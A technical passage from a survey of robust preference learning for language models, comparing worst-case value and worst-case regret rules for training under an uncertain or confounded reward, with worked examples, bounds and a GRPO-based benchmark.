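### The mix of annotator groups

Two methods from 2024 let the adversary change how much each group counts. Xu and colleagues describe both. Group robust preference optimisation, by Ramesh and colleagues, uses a separate preference dataset for each group $g$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_g w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta),$$

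where $\mathcal L_g$ is the group's DPO loss and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1. The worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, does not need to know the groups in advance. It alternates between assigning data to groups and fitting a reward function to each, then trains a policy for the group that fares worst. Whether the worst-off group is the right target is a separate question.

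This kind of set need not be centred on the mix of judges in the log. In the jargon example, it includes every mix from all novices to all experts, so the share preferring jargon ranges from 10% to 80%, which includes the true 45%. Because the range also includes 50%, minimising the worst group's loss leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged.

A developer can do better by knowing more about the users. If experts are at most half of all users, the share of users who prefer the jargon-heavy answer is between 10% and 45%. Minimising the worst-case loss then fits 45% and gives the jargon-heavy answer 40% of the time, which matches training on labels from randomly assigned judges. The policy now favours the other answer, against the majority in the log, which was impossible with any of the per-pair sets centred on the log.

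This requires honest labels from every group and no further confounding within a group. If no novice judged technical prompts, there is no novice loss to reweight. A rater's temporary state, such as strain, also remains hidden unless someone records it or the method treats strained raters as a group. Anonymous labels hide persistent disagreement, so MaxMin-RLHF also needs repeated labels from the same people or assumptions about the form of the groups' reward functions.

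A KL set can protect unknown groups without inferring them. If a group supplied a share $s$ of the data, its distribution is within a KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$ from that of the full dataset. A radius of $\log10\approx2.3$ therefore covers every group that supplied at least a tenth of the comparisons. It also covers any other tenth of the data, including one made up entirely of mistakes, so the set is much larger than it would need to be if the groups were known.

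### Whether a ball around the log covers confounding

A ball around the observed data covers an unmodelled hidden confounder only if the ball contains the unconfounded distribution. The table gives the smallest radius at which each set includes a 45% share when the share in the log is 73%.

| What the adversary may change | Smallest radius that covers the jargon error | Largest radius in the main experiments |
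|---|---|---|
| Label share, by absolute difference (Li) | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Label share, by chi-squared divergence (Kim) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Recorded ranking, by total variation (Wu) | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Whole distribution, by KL divergence (Xu) | 0.17 if the log contains only this pair | set through $\tau$ |
| Whole distribution, by $W_1$ distance | 0.28 times the cost of changing a label | not tested |
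| Prompts only | none | not applicable |

The per-pair and ranking sets in these experiments were all too small for an error of this size, but larger sets would have a drawback. If a single pair has an error of 0.28, Li and colleagues' set must have a radius of 0.28 for *every* pair. Each pair with a recorded share between 22% and 78% would then have no effect on a policy that can fit pairs separately.

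Another problem with WDPO is that the theorem behind its gradient penalty assumes a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, while the error from confounding stays the same size. A developer can keep the penalty large, but the theorem then no longer justifies it as an approximation to a fixed Wasserstein set.

A set based on the marginal sensitivity model could replace these balls in the per-pair loss, because it also produces a range of preference shares. When only a tiny fraction of users judge a pair, $\Lambda=1.25$ turns a recorded share of 60% into a range of 50% to 68%, close to DPO-PRO's range at $\rho=0.04$. The developer would then have to justify an assumption about who judges, which is easier to check against what is known about the users than a chi-squared radius is. The trained policy would still only weaken or cancel the log's preferences. Reversing a wrong preference requires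 information from outside the confounded log, such as the mix of users or a sample of labels from randomly assigned judges.

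## Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Suppose a hidden confounder affects who judges a pair of answers, so the developer knows only that the share $s$ of users who prefer answer A to answer B is between 45% and 70%. If the developer gives A with probability $p$, a proportion $ps+(1-p)(1-s)$ of users get the answer they prefer.

That proportion is $0.55-0.10p$ when $s$ is 45% and $0.30+0.40p$ when $s$ is 70%. The lower of the two is highest at $p=0.5$, where both equal 50%, so a developer who maximises worst-case value gives A and B equally often. But if 70% of users turn out to prefer A, always giving A would have satisfied 70% of users instead of 50%, so the even mixture has a regret of 0.20.

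Minimising worst-case regret leads to a different choice. When $s$ is 45%, the best policy always gives B, and the shortfall against it is $0.10p$. When $s$ is 70%, the best policy always gives A, and the shortfall is $0.40(1-p)$. Both shortfalls equal 0.08 at $p=0.8$, and every other mixture has a higher worst-case regret. From here on, "the value rule" means maximising worst-case value and "the regret rule" means minimising worst-case regret.

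Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula for two options. If A's value lies between $L_A$ and $U_A$, B's lies between $L_B$ and $U_B$, and either could be better, the regret rule gives B the fraction

$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)}.$$

The numerator is the most that always giving A could lose, here $0.55-0.45=0.10$, and the other term is the most that always giving B could lose, $0.70-0.30=0.40$. B therefore gets a fifth. Manski argues for splitting because it makes the larger of the two possible errors smaller, though it risks both. In Manski's setting the two values vary separately, so the value rule always picks the option with the better lower bound, which would be A. The value rule splits here only because the two shares add up to 100%, so A's worst case is B's best.

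The value rule also depends on where the value scale has its zero. If the developer measures value as the win rate against a reference policy that gives A 20% of the time, the value rule gives A 20% of the time instead of 50%. The regret rule gives A 80% of the time on either scale. Apart from a factor of two, the two measures of value differ by an amount that depends on $s$ but not on $p$, and this amount cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. This is an advantage of regret in preference training, because we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

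### From reward distributions to one average reward

Wang and colleagues apply the regret rule to a reward model that may be wrong. Each user has their own reward function, so a population corresponds to a distribution $P$ over reward functions. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ across prompts, answers and users. Their problem, distributionally robust regret optimisation, is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\,\mathcal U_\delta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_P(\pi')-J_P(\pi)\Big].$$

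The uncertainty set $\mathcal U_\delta$ contains every $P$ within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward $\hat r$ on each prompt. The developer commits to a policy $\pi$, the adversary then picks $P$ from this set, and $\pi$ is compared with the best policy for that $P$.

Worst-case regret is usually hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that even evaluating a policy's worst-case regret over a Wasserstein set is NP-hard for a simple class of losses, so no known method solves every case quickly. The worst-case loss is easy to compute for the same class. Preference training avoids this difficulty because a policy's value is linear in the reward.

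Linearity means that $P$ matters only through its mean reward, and the possible mean rewards form a simple set. If $P$ is within $\delta$ of $\hat r$, so is its mean, because the average of many differences can't be larger than their average size. Conversely, any list of rewards $s$ within $\delta$ of $\hat r$ is the mean of some distribution in the set, such as the one in which every user has exactly the rewards $s$. On a prompt with $n$ possible answers, the set of distributions therefore reduces to a ball,

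$$\sum_{i=1}^n|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

The adversary may raise or lower any scores, provided the sizes of the changes add up to at most $\delta$. Wang and colleagues' theory also covers other measures of the distance between reward lists, but they use this one for training.

The developer can also solve the problem separately for each prompt if the policy can choose its answers to each prompt freely, because neither the policy's probabilities nor the adversary's budget then carries over from one prompt to the next. For a language model, solving each prompt separately is an approximation, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

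### The adversary's move

For one prompt, Wang and colleagues find the worst-case regret of a policy exactly:

$$R(\pi)=\max_i\Big\{\hat r_i-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j+\delta(1-\pi_i)\Big\}.$$

The first two terms measure how far answer $i$'s score exceeds the policy's average score. The last term is the increase in regret when the adversary adds its whole budget to answer $i$'s score. A rival policy that always gives answer $i$ then gains $\delta$, while $\pi$ gains only $\delta\pi_i$. Spreading the budget or choosing a rival that mixes answers cannot increase the worst-case regret, because regret is convex in each choice and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner.

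The adversary therefore targets the answer with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, one that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. Under the value rule it does the reverse and takes $\delta$ away from the answer the policy gives most often. The worst-case value is

$$\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

and the only way to limit the damage is to make the largest probability smaller. The best policy under this rule gives equal probability to some number of top-scoring answers and nothing to the rest.

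### The water-filling policy

Let $t$ be the highest value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ over all answers $i$. The worst-case regret is then $\delta+t-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j$. For a given $t$, the policy must give each answer whose score $\hat r_i$ is above $t$ a probability of at least $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$. Any remaining probability should go to the highest-scoring answer.

Lowering the level $t$ by a small amount $h$ reduces the regret by $h$, but it also moves a probability of $h/\delta$ from the top answer to each other answer above the level. This move adds back $h/\delta$ times the sum of those answers' gaps from the top score. The best level is therefore reached when the gaps add up to at least $\delta$ or the required probabilities add up to 1, whichever happens first. Wang and colleagues call the result water-filling because more answers stand above the level as it drops, and each gets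 probability in proportion to its height above the level.

Suppose the proxy rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 and the radius is 0.5. The gap between the first two rewards is 0.2, which is less than the radius, so the level $t$ falls below 0.8. It stops at $t=0.65$, where the required probabilities of the first two answers add up to 1. The first answer gets $(1.0-0.65)/0.5=0.7$, the second gets $(0.8-0.65)/0.5=0.3$, and the third gets 0 because its reward is below the level.

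| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top score | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value rule | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret rule | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The value rule has higher worst-case regret here than a policy that ignores the uncertainty. Its regret is greatest when the true value of the top-scoring answer is above its score, because the rule's policy gives that answer only half the time.

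The two rules also respond differently to a larger radius.

| Radius | Regret rule | Value rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.3 | (0.83, 0.17, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 5 | (0.40, 0.36, 0.24) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

Both rules end up near a uniform policy as the radius grows. The value rule changes the policy in jumps and loses the order of the scores in the process, while the regret rule keeps that order at every radius.

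Fiechtner and Blanchet found a similar pattern in the newsvendor problem. A seller buys papers at 0.10, sells them at 2.00, and must order before knowing demand, which is about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The seller orders 111.5 papers under the value rule, 116.6 when ignoring uncertainty, and 125.5 under the regret rule. The value rule gives 1.02 more worst-case profit than the regret rule, out of about 167. But its worst-case regret is 8.79, compared with 6.04 for ignoring uncertainty and 3.07 for the regret rule.

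### Coverage and the bounds on regret

Wang and colleagues also bound how much each rule can lose under the true reward. They weight the error on each answer by $\mu(y\mid x)$, the share of answer $y$ in the data that trained the reward model. The uncertainty set now contains every $r$ for which the average over prompts of $\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,|r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)|$ is at most $\varepsilon$. An error on a rare answer adds little to this sum, so the answer's reward may be far from its score. They consider only policies within a fixed distance of the reference policy, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the one with the highest true reward.

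Two numbers describe coverage. Absolute coverage compares a policy with the data, and relative coverage compares the difference between two policies with the data:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C(\pi',\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{|\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)|}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

In both, a high number means poor coverage. If the true reward is in the set, then

$$\text{regret of the value rule}\le2\varepsilon\,C(\pi^\dagger),\qquad \text{regret of the regret rule}\le2\varepsilon\max_{\pi'}C(\pi',\pi^\dagger),$$

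where the last maximum covers only policies that are best for some reward in the set.

The proof for the value rule compares the chosen policy with $\pi^\dagger$. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower the value of a policy $\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon C(\pi)$, so the worst-case value of $\pi^\dagger$ is its proxy value minus $\varepsilon C(\pi^\dagger)$. The chosen policy has a worst-case value at least as high, and its true value can't be below its worst case. The true value of $\pi^\dagger$ is at most its proxy value plus $\varepsilon C(\pi^\dagger)$, so it exceeds the true value of the chosen policy by at most $2\varepsilon C(\pi^\dagger)$.

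For the regret rule, the chosen policy's true regret is at most its worst-case regret, which is at most the worst-case regret of $\pi^\dagger$. Any rival $\pi'$ has a true advantage over $\pi^\dagger$ of zero or less, so its proxy advantage is at most $\varepsilon C(\pi',\pi^\dagger)$. The adversary can add up to the same amount again, so the rival's worst-case advantage over $\pi^\dagger$ is at most $2\varepsilon C(\pi',\pi^\dagger)$.

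The relative bound can be much tighter. Suppose one answer makes up 0.2% of the data and all other answers are well covered. The best policy gives that answer 2% of the time, and every rival gives it between 1.8% and 2.2%. Absolute coverage is then 10, but relative coverage is only 1. An error in the answer's score hardly changes how the policies compare, because it affects them all almost equally.

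The bound that uses relative coverage can also be much looser. If the best policy uses only common answers but a rare answer is best under some plausible reward, the relative number includes the rare answer and the absolute number does not. Wang and colleagues write that relative coverage explains why bounds for the value rule can be looser, but their inequalities allow either rule to have the looser bound.

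Maximising worst-case value and minimising worst-case regret can produce different policies. Suppose A makes up 90% of the data and scores 0.6, B makes up 10% and scores 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The adversary can move B's reward by up to 0.5. The value rule always gives A, as a developer who ignored the uncertainty would. The regret rule gives B 40% of the time, because B's reward could be as high as 1.0.

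Kurtz and van Parys (*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, 2026) find it paradoxical that the regret criterion can lead to more optimistic decisions than no robustness at all. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether decisions should be more or less optimistic depends on the payoffs. For example, ordering extra newspapers makes sense when each costs 0.10 and might sell for 2.00.

For language models, the reply seems weaker where coverage is thin. In Gans's example of over-optimisation, a rare answer, with a reference probability of 2%, scored highest of three but was the worst. If the data have the same mix of answers as the reference policy and $\varepsilon=0.21$, the set just includes the true acceptabilities. The value rule then keeps the reference policy, with an average acceptability of 0.74. The regret rule, with no limit on how far the policy may move, gives the rare answer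 half the probability and reduces acceptability to 0.65. That move has a KL divergence of about 1.6, so a limit well below this would prevent it. Such a limit matters more for the regret rule than for the value rule when the set allows large errors on rare answers.

### Pessimism in offline preference learning

The value rule is a form of pessimism, an older idea in offline learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed log and can't try anything new. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the simplest version, which subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest result.

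Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, brought this to preference training with the objective

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded comparisons. There is no fixed radius. The adversary may pick any reward function in the model class, but one that contradicts the data has a high loss, and the number $\eta$ sets how much that loss counts. Subtracting the reward of a baseline policy removes the arbitrary zero of the reward scale, so the method maximises a worst-case improvement, not a worst-case level.

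For suitable reward classes, Liu and colleagues prove that this problem has the same solution as minimising the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which is lower when the model gives the baseline's answers higher probability. If the baseline is the set of preferred answers in the log, the imitation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on those answers. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the log contains one comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO drives the second answer's probability to zero but does not determine how to divide the rest between the first and third, so a policy that gives the third answer half the time also minimises the DPO loss. Adding the imitation loss moves all the probability to the first answer.

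Their bound compares the learned policy with any chosen policy $\pi$. With high probability, the shortfall in true reward is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class. When it appeared, the result was notable because it covered general reward classes and applied to a method that people could run. Earlier theory mostly required linear rewards or algorithms too expensive for language models.

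The constants are so large that, with $R=5$, $C=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound stays above 5, the largest possible loss, until $N$ reaches nearly 90 million. The bound is useful mainly because it requires the data to cover only the policy $\pi$ that the developer wants to match, not every policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a general move in offline learning towards this weaker requirement. The bound for the regret rule partly loses this advantage because it also depends on every plausible rival.

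Worst-case value is an extreme form of pessimism. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, place it on a scale. Given several plausible rewards for an answer, they replace the single score with

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0, $\tilde r$ is close to the mean of 0.8 when $\beta$ is large. It falls to 0.70 at $\beta=1$ and 0.16 at $\beta=0.1$, and approaches the minimum of 0 as $\beta$ approaches zero. Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but it doesn't reflect the agreement among the eight models that gave a 1. For normally distributed rewards, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes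 the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on this reward model did well on film reviews and summaries, though only with fairly small models.

All these methods treat disagreement between models or a lack of data as the sign of danger, but confounding can occur without either. Ten reward models trained on the same jargon-heavy log would all score jargon highly, so the penalty would be close to zero.

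### When the true reward lies outside the set

Every guarantee above requires the true reward to be in the uncertainty set. If it lies outside, the loss is still limited. When the set is the unweighted ball, a total error 0.1 beyond the radius raises a policy's worst-case regret by at most 0.1. But the log alone is not enough to determine how far outside the set the true reward lies.

A developer who sets the radius from sampling error will shrink it as data arrive, but the error from confounding doesn't shrink. In the jargon example, the fitted advantage of the jargon-heavy answer was 0.99, when labels from randomly assigned judges would have given −0.20. If the second figure is the true advantage, the set needs a radius of about 1.2 to include it. Suppose the radius is 1.2 at 1,000 comparisons and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The regret rule then gives the jargon-heavy answer 91%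 of the time at 1,000 comparisons. At 4,000 the radius is 0.6, less than the fitted advantage, so the policy always gives the jargon-heavy answer, even though its true advantage is still −0.20.

Even with a radius that covers the error, the regret rule does little better here than always giving jargon. Its true regret is 0.18, against 0.20 for jargon alone and 0.10 for the value rule's even mixture. The regret rule hedges so little because the set is symmetric and therefore also includes a reward function under which jargon is better by 2.2, where an even mixture would have a regret of 1.1. A developer who knew that experts were over-represented could rule out the half of the set containing that function, and the regret rule would then give a very different answer.

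With the unweighted ball, neither rule can reverse the preference in the logged data, because both always give a higher-scoring answer at least as much probability as a lower-scoring one. The coverage-weighted set can reverse it, but this depends on how common each answer is in the data, not on who judged it.

The number of possible answers also causes difficulty, because the ball adds up errors over every complete answer the model could write. If a million answers each have a score that is wrong by 0.1, the true reward is 100,000 away from the proxy, and a radius that large would spread the policy over a huge number of poor answers. Wang and colleagues' training algorithm uses a small group of sampled answers and a rescaled budget, so the exact guarantee for the full list doesn't directly apply to it.

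### If the proxy ranks answers correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that if each answer's true reward is an increasing function of its proxy score, the regret rule's policy has at least as high a true reward as the value rule's at the same radius. The result holds however inaccurate the scores are, as long as they rank the answers correctly.

The proof compares how much probability each policy gives to the best $j$ answers. The regret rule spreads its probability over some number $k$ of top answers, with more on the higher-scoring ones, so the best $j$ of them get at least $j/k$. The value rule divides its probability equally among $m$ answers, and $m$ is never smaller than $k$, because an answer that enters the regret rule's policy also enters the value rule's at the same radius or earlier. Its best $j$ answers therefore get $j/m$, which is no more than $j/k$. Writing $t_j$ for the true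 reward of the $j$-th answer, the difference in value between the two policies is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\big(\text{extra probability on the best } j \text{ answers}\big)\,(t_j-t_{j+1}),$$

and no term in this sum is negative.

The theorem assumes that the ranking is right. In that case the developer needs no hedge, because always giving the top-scoring answer is better than either rule. The theorem shows that the regret rule loses less value when caution turns out to have been unnecessary.

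The finding that the value rule is too cautious also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose the adversary can move each score by up to 0.25, instead of dividing a total of 0.5 among them. Wang and colleagues show that the regret rule gives the same policy as before, which in the three-answer example is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The value rule now always gives the top-scoring answer, because the adversary lowers every score by 0.25 whatever the policy does. When the ranking is correct, the value rule therefore earns at least as much as the regret rule, which reverses the theorem's conclusion.

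Confounding can break the premise, as it does when experts' labels put jargon first. In the three-answer example, suppose the true rewards of the top two answers are swapped, to 0.8 and 1.0. The swap changes the rewards by 0.4 in total, which is within the radius of 0.5. The regret rule then earns 0.86, the value rule 0.90, and always giving the top-scoring answer 0.80. The regret rule's guarantee still holds, since its regret of 0.14 is below 0.21, but it no longer does better than the value rule.

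How often this matters depends on how often the proxy reverses close pairs. Random noise that flips fewer than half the labels preserves a pair's order in a large enough sample, so the theorem is most relevant to such errors.

### Disagreement between users

The set that Wang and colleagues define over distributions of reward functions does not protect users who differ from the average, because the policy depends only on the mean reward. A population in which everyone values an answer at 0.5 leads to the same policy as one in which half value it at 1 and half at 0.

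This follows because the objective averages over users. A developer who cares about the worst-off annotator type must calculate value or regret separately for each type, which requires data on what each type prefers.

Disagreement still affects the result indirectly, by shifting the centre of the set. In the population where 90% of people mildly favoured A and 10% strongly favoured B, the Bradley–Terry fit wrongly ranks A above B by 0.41, when B is better on average by 0.38. The radius must be at least 0.79 to cover this error, even if data are unlimited and judges are assigned at random, so that there is no confounding.

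### When an absolute floor matters

The value rule gives most weight to situations where every policy does badly, including those the developer can do little to improve. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) reports that Agarwal and Zhang showed in 2022 that this weighting can increase regret when the unavoidable loss differs between plausible distributions.

Suppose there are two possibilities. In the first, users want something the model can't provide, and answers A and B are worth 0.10 and 0.12. In the second, they are worth 0.90 and 0.40. Under the value rule, the model always gives B, which is better than A by 0.02 in the first case and worse by 0.50 in the second. Under the regret rule, it gives A 96% of the time, and its expected loss relative to the better answer is at most 0.02 in either case.

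If reward measures benefit in the right units, the value rule's choice is hard to defend, because a gain of 0.02 is worth the same wherever it occurs. The case for the rule has to rest on a threshold. For example, a hospital might allow an assistant to answer questions about doses only if its answers are worth at least some minimum under every plausible reward. Low regret doesn't establish this, because a policy can have no regret even when every available answer is dangerous and the hospital shouldn't use the assistant. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* defends pessimism on similar grounds for medical treatment and self-driving cars, where an option with little evidence behind it can do serious harm.

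A floor on value requires a meaningful zero and a limit on how bad an answer can be, and preference comparisons supply neither. Asking people whether each answer meets a fixed standard could supply the zero. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) explains that if both options' values are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule maximises the worst-case value, so the criterion can't be used to choose between rules.

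A developer can combine the two criteria by minimising worst-case regret among the policies that meet a floor on worst-case value. Suppose the floor in the three-answer example is 0.60. The regret rule's policy just misses it, at 0.59. The combined rule gives the answers probabilities of about (0.67, 0.33, 0) and has a worst-case regret of 0.23. Meeting the floor raises worst-case regret by about 0.02, while switching to the value rule would raise it by 0.14.

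## Fine-tuning a language model for low worst-case regret

The water-filling solution needs the score and probability of every possible answer to a prompt, and a language model can give far too many answers to list. Wang and colleagues therefore implement the rule for minimising worst-case regret by changing the reward in an ordinary training algorithm that works from a few sampled answers.

### Group relative policy optimisation

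That algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train models in mathematics. PPO, the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, so training needs far fewer computing resources.

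For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers from a frozen copy of the current policy, $\bar\pi$. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm converts each score $\hat r_k$ into an advantage:

$$A_k=\frac{\hat r_k-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Clipping limits each step. With the usual setting of 0.2, the objective stops improving once a good answer's probability is 20% above its value under the frozen copy, or a bad answer's is 20% below.

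### From worst-case regret to a bonus

For one prompt, minimising worst-case regret with radius $\delta$ is the same as maximising

$$\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j-\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big).$$

A small increase in $\pi_i$ adds $\hat r_i$ per unit through the first term and, if answer $i$ attains the maximum, a further $\delta$ per unit through the second. Training should therefore add $\delta$ to the reward of that one answer. The value rule instead subtracts $\delta$ from the reward of the most probable answer.

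The trouble is that the answer attaining the maximum may not be in the sample. Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version, $\tau\log\sum_i e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$, which spreads the bonus over many answers. Answer $i$ now gets $\delta\sigma_i$, where

$$\sigma_i=\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the bonus on a few answers. The smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most $\tau\log n$ for $n$ possible answers, but this bound is weak for a language model because $n$ is so large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, $\log n$ is about 1,500.

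The denominator of $\sigma_i$ is still a sum over every possible answer, so the algorithm estimates it by importance sampling. It weights each sampled answer by $e^{(\hat r-\delta\pi)/\tau}$ divided by its probability of being sampled, then divides by the sum of the weights in the group. Wang and colleagues bound the error of this estimate, but the bound holds only if the group is large enough. At 95% confidence, a group of 16 is large enough only if no answer's weight can exceed about 1.35 times the average.

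Probabilities of whole answers are also too small to compute with comfortably. The final algorithm divides each one by the group's total, giving $\tilde\pi_k=\bar\pi_k/\sum_l\bar\pi_l$, and uses a rescaled radius $\tilde\delta=(G/n)\,\delta$. In practice $\tilde\delta$ is a tuning parameter. The reward that enters GRPO is

$$\tilde r_k=\hat r_k+\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\,\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{u_k}{\sum_l u_l},\qquad u_k=\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\,e^{(\hat r_k-\tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k)/\tau}.$$

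Everything else in GRPO stays the same. The extra computation is negligible, because the model already computes the token probabilities when it generates the answers. This simplicity depends on measuring reward error by the sum of absolute errors. Under most other distances, the bonus for one answer would depend on the probabilities of unsampled answers.

### A radius that grows with distance from the reference

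Reward models tend to be less accurate on answers unlike those they were trained on, so a radius that suits the start of training may be too small later. Wang and colleagues motivate a growing radius with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let $h(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$ be the proxy's error on answer $y$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. Then for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)]\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h(y)}\big]\Big].$$

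This follows from the exact solution to KL-penalised training. If we treat $h$ as the reward and $1/\lambda$ as the penalty $\beta$, the highest KL-penalised reward any policy can achieve is $\beta\log Z$, which is the second term.

Suppose the proxy is wrong by 0.1 on most of the reference policy's answers but by 3 on one in a thousand. The reference policy's average error is then about 0.10. A policy that gives only the badly scored answers has an average error of 3, and its KL divergence from the reference is $\log1000\approx6.9$. The inequality gives roughly how far a policy must diverge from the reference before its average error can be that large.

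The second term contains the unknown true reward, so the inequality gives the radius a shape but not a size. Wang and colleagues set

$$\tilde\delta=\tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and tune $\alpha$. They use the KL divergence only to set the radius and don't penalise the policy for moving. In the reported runs with a growing radius, $\tilde\delta_0$ was zero and the KL estimate was an average over the last 20 updates.

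A radius that starts at zero is a poor match for confounding, because the estimated reward can be wrong before the policy has moved. In the jargon example, the reward gap between two ordinary answers is already off by about 1.2 at that point.

### One update on four answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Take a radius of $\tilde\delta=1$, a temperature of $\tau=0.5$ and a group of four answers.

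| Answer | Proxy reward | Share of group's probability | Bonus | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −1.47 | −1.46 |

For B, the exponent is $(0.9-0.1)/0.5=1.6$, and $e^{1.6}/0.1\approx49.5$. The numbers for all four responses add up to about 72.3, so B's weight is 0.68 and its bonus is $1\times4\times0.68\times0.1=0.27$. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce A most strongly. With the bonus, it reinforces B most strongly, because B scores nearly as well as A and the policy rarely gives it. D is just as rare as B but scores badly, so its bonus is the smallest.

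The bonus makes the policy concentrate more slowly on a single answer, but it also favours any rare answer that the proxy scores highly. In Gans's example of over-optimisation, the worst of the three answers was the rare one with the highest proxy score, and it would receive the largest bonus.

A single very unlikely answer can also dominate the estimate. If D's original probability were 1,000 times lower, its importance weight would be far larger than the others and B's bonus would fall from 0.27 to 0.002. Differences of that size are normal for long answers. Two 100-token answers whose tokens have typical probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 differ in total probability by a factor of about 38,000. As written, the formula should therefore often produce almost no bonus. This is hard to reconcile with the gains reported below, so the code may measure probability differently, for example per token.

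### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 0.5 billion parameters, on the opening requests of HH-RLHF conversations. They ignored the recorded preferences. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 answers of up to 128 tokens per prompt. They ran every setting with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters. A larger reward model, the held-out evaluator, stood in for the true reward. To improve the proxy, Wang and colleagues used the evaluator to label 20,000 pairs of answers and fine-tuned the proxy on these labels. The two models then scored the same answer higher in 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs.

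Besides PPO, GRPO and the value rule, the comparison included four published remedies for over-optimisation. Two used five reward models. One of these averaged the models' scores, and the other also subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them. BSPO used an extra model to judge which tokens the preference data support and treated unsupported ones as very bad. InfoRM trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences.

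The table shows each method's highest evaluator score, measured as an improvement over the starting model. The last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, which used the proxy without the extra fine-tuning.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rule, smooth bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 1.20 |
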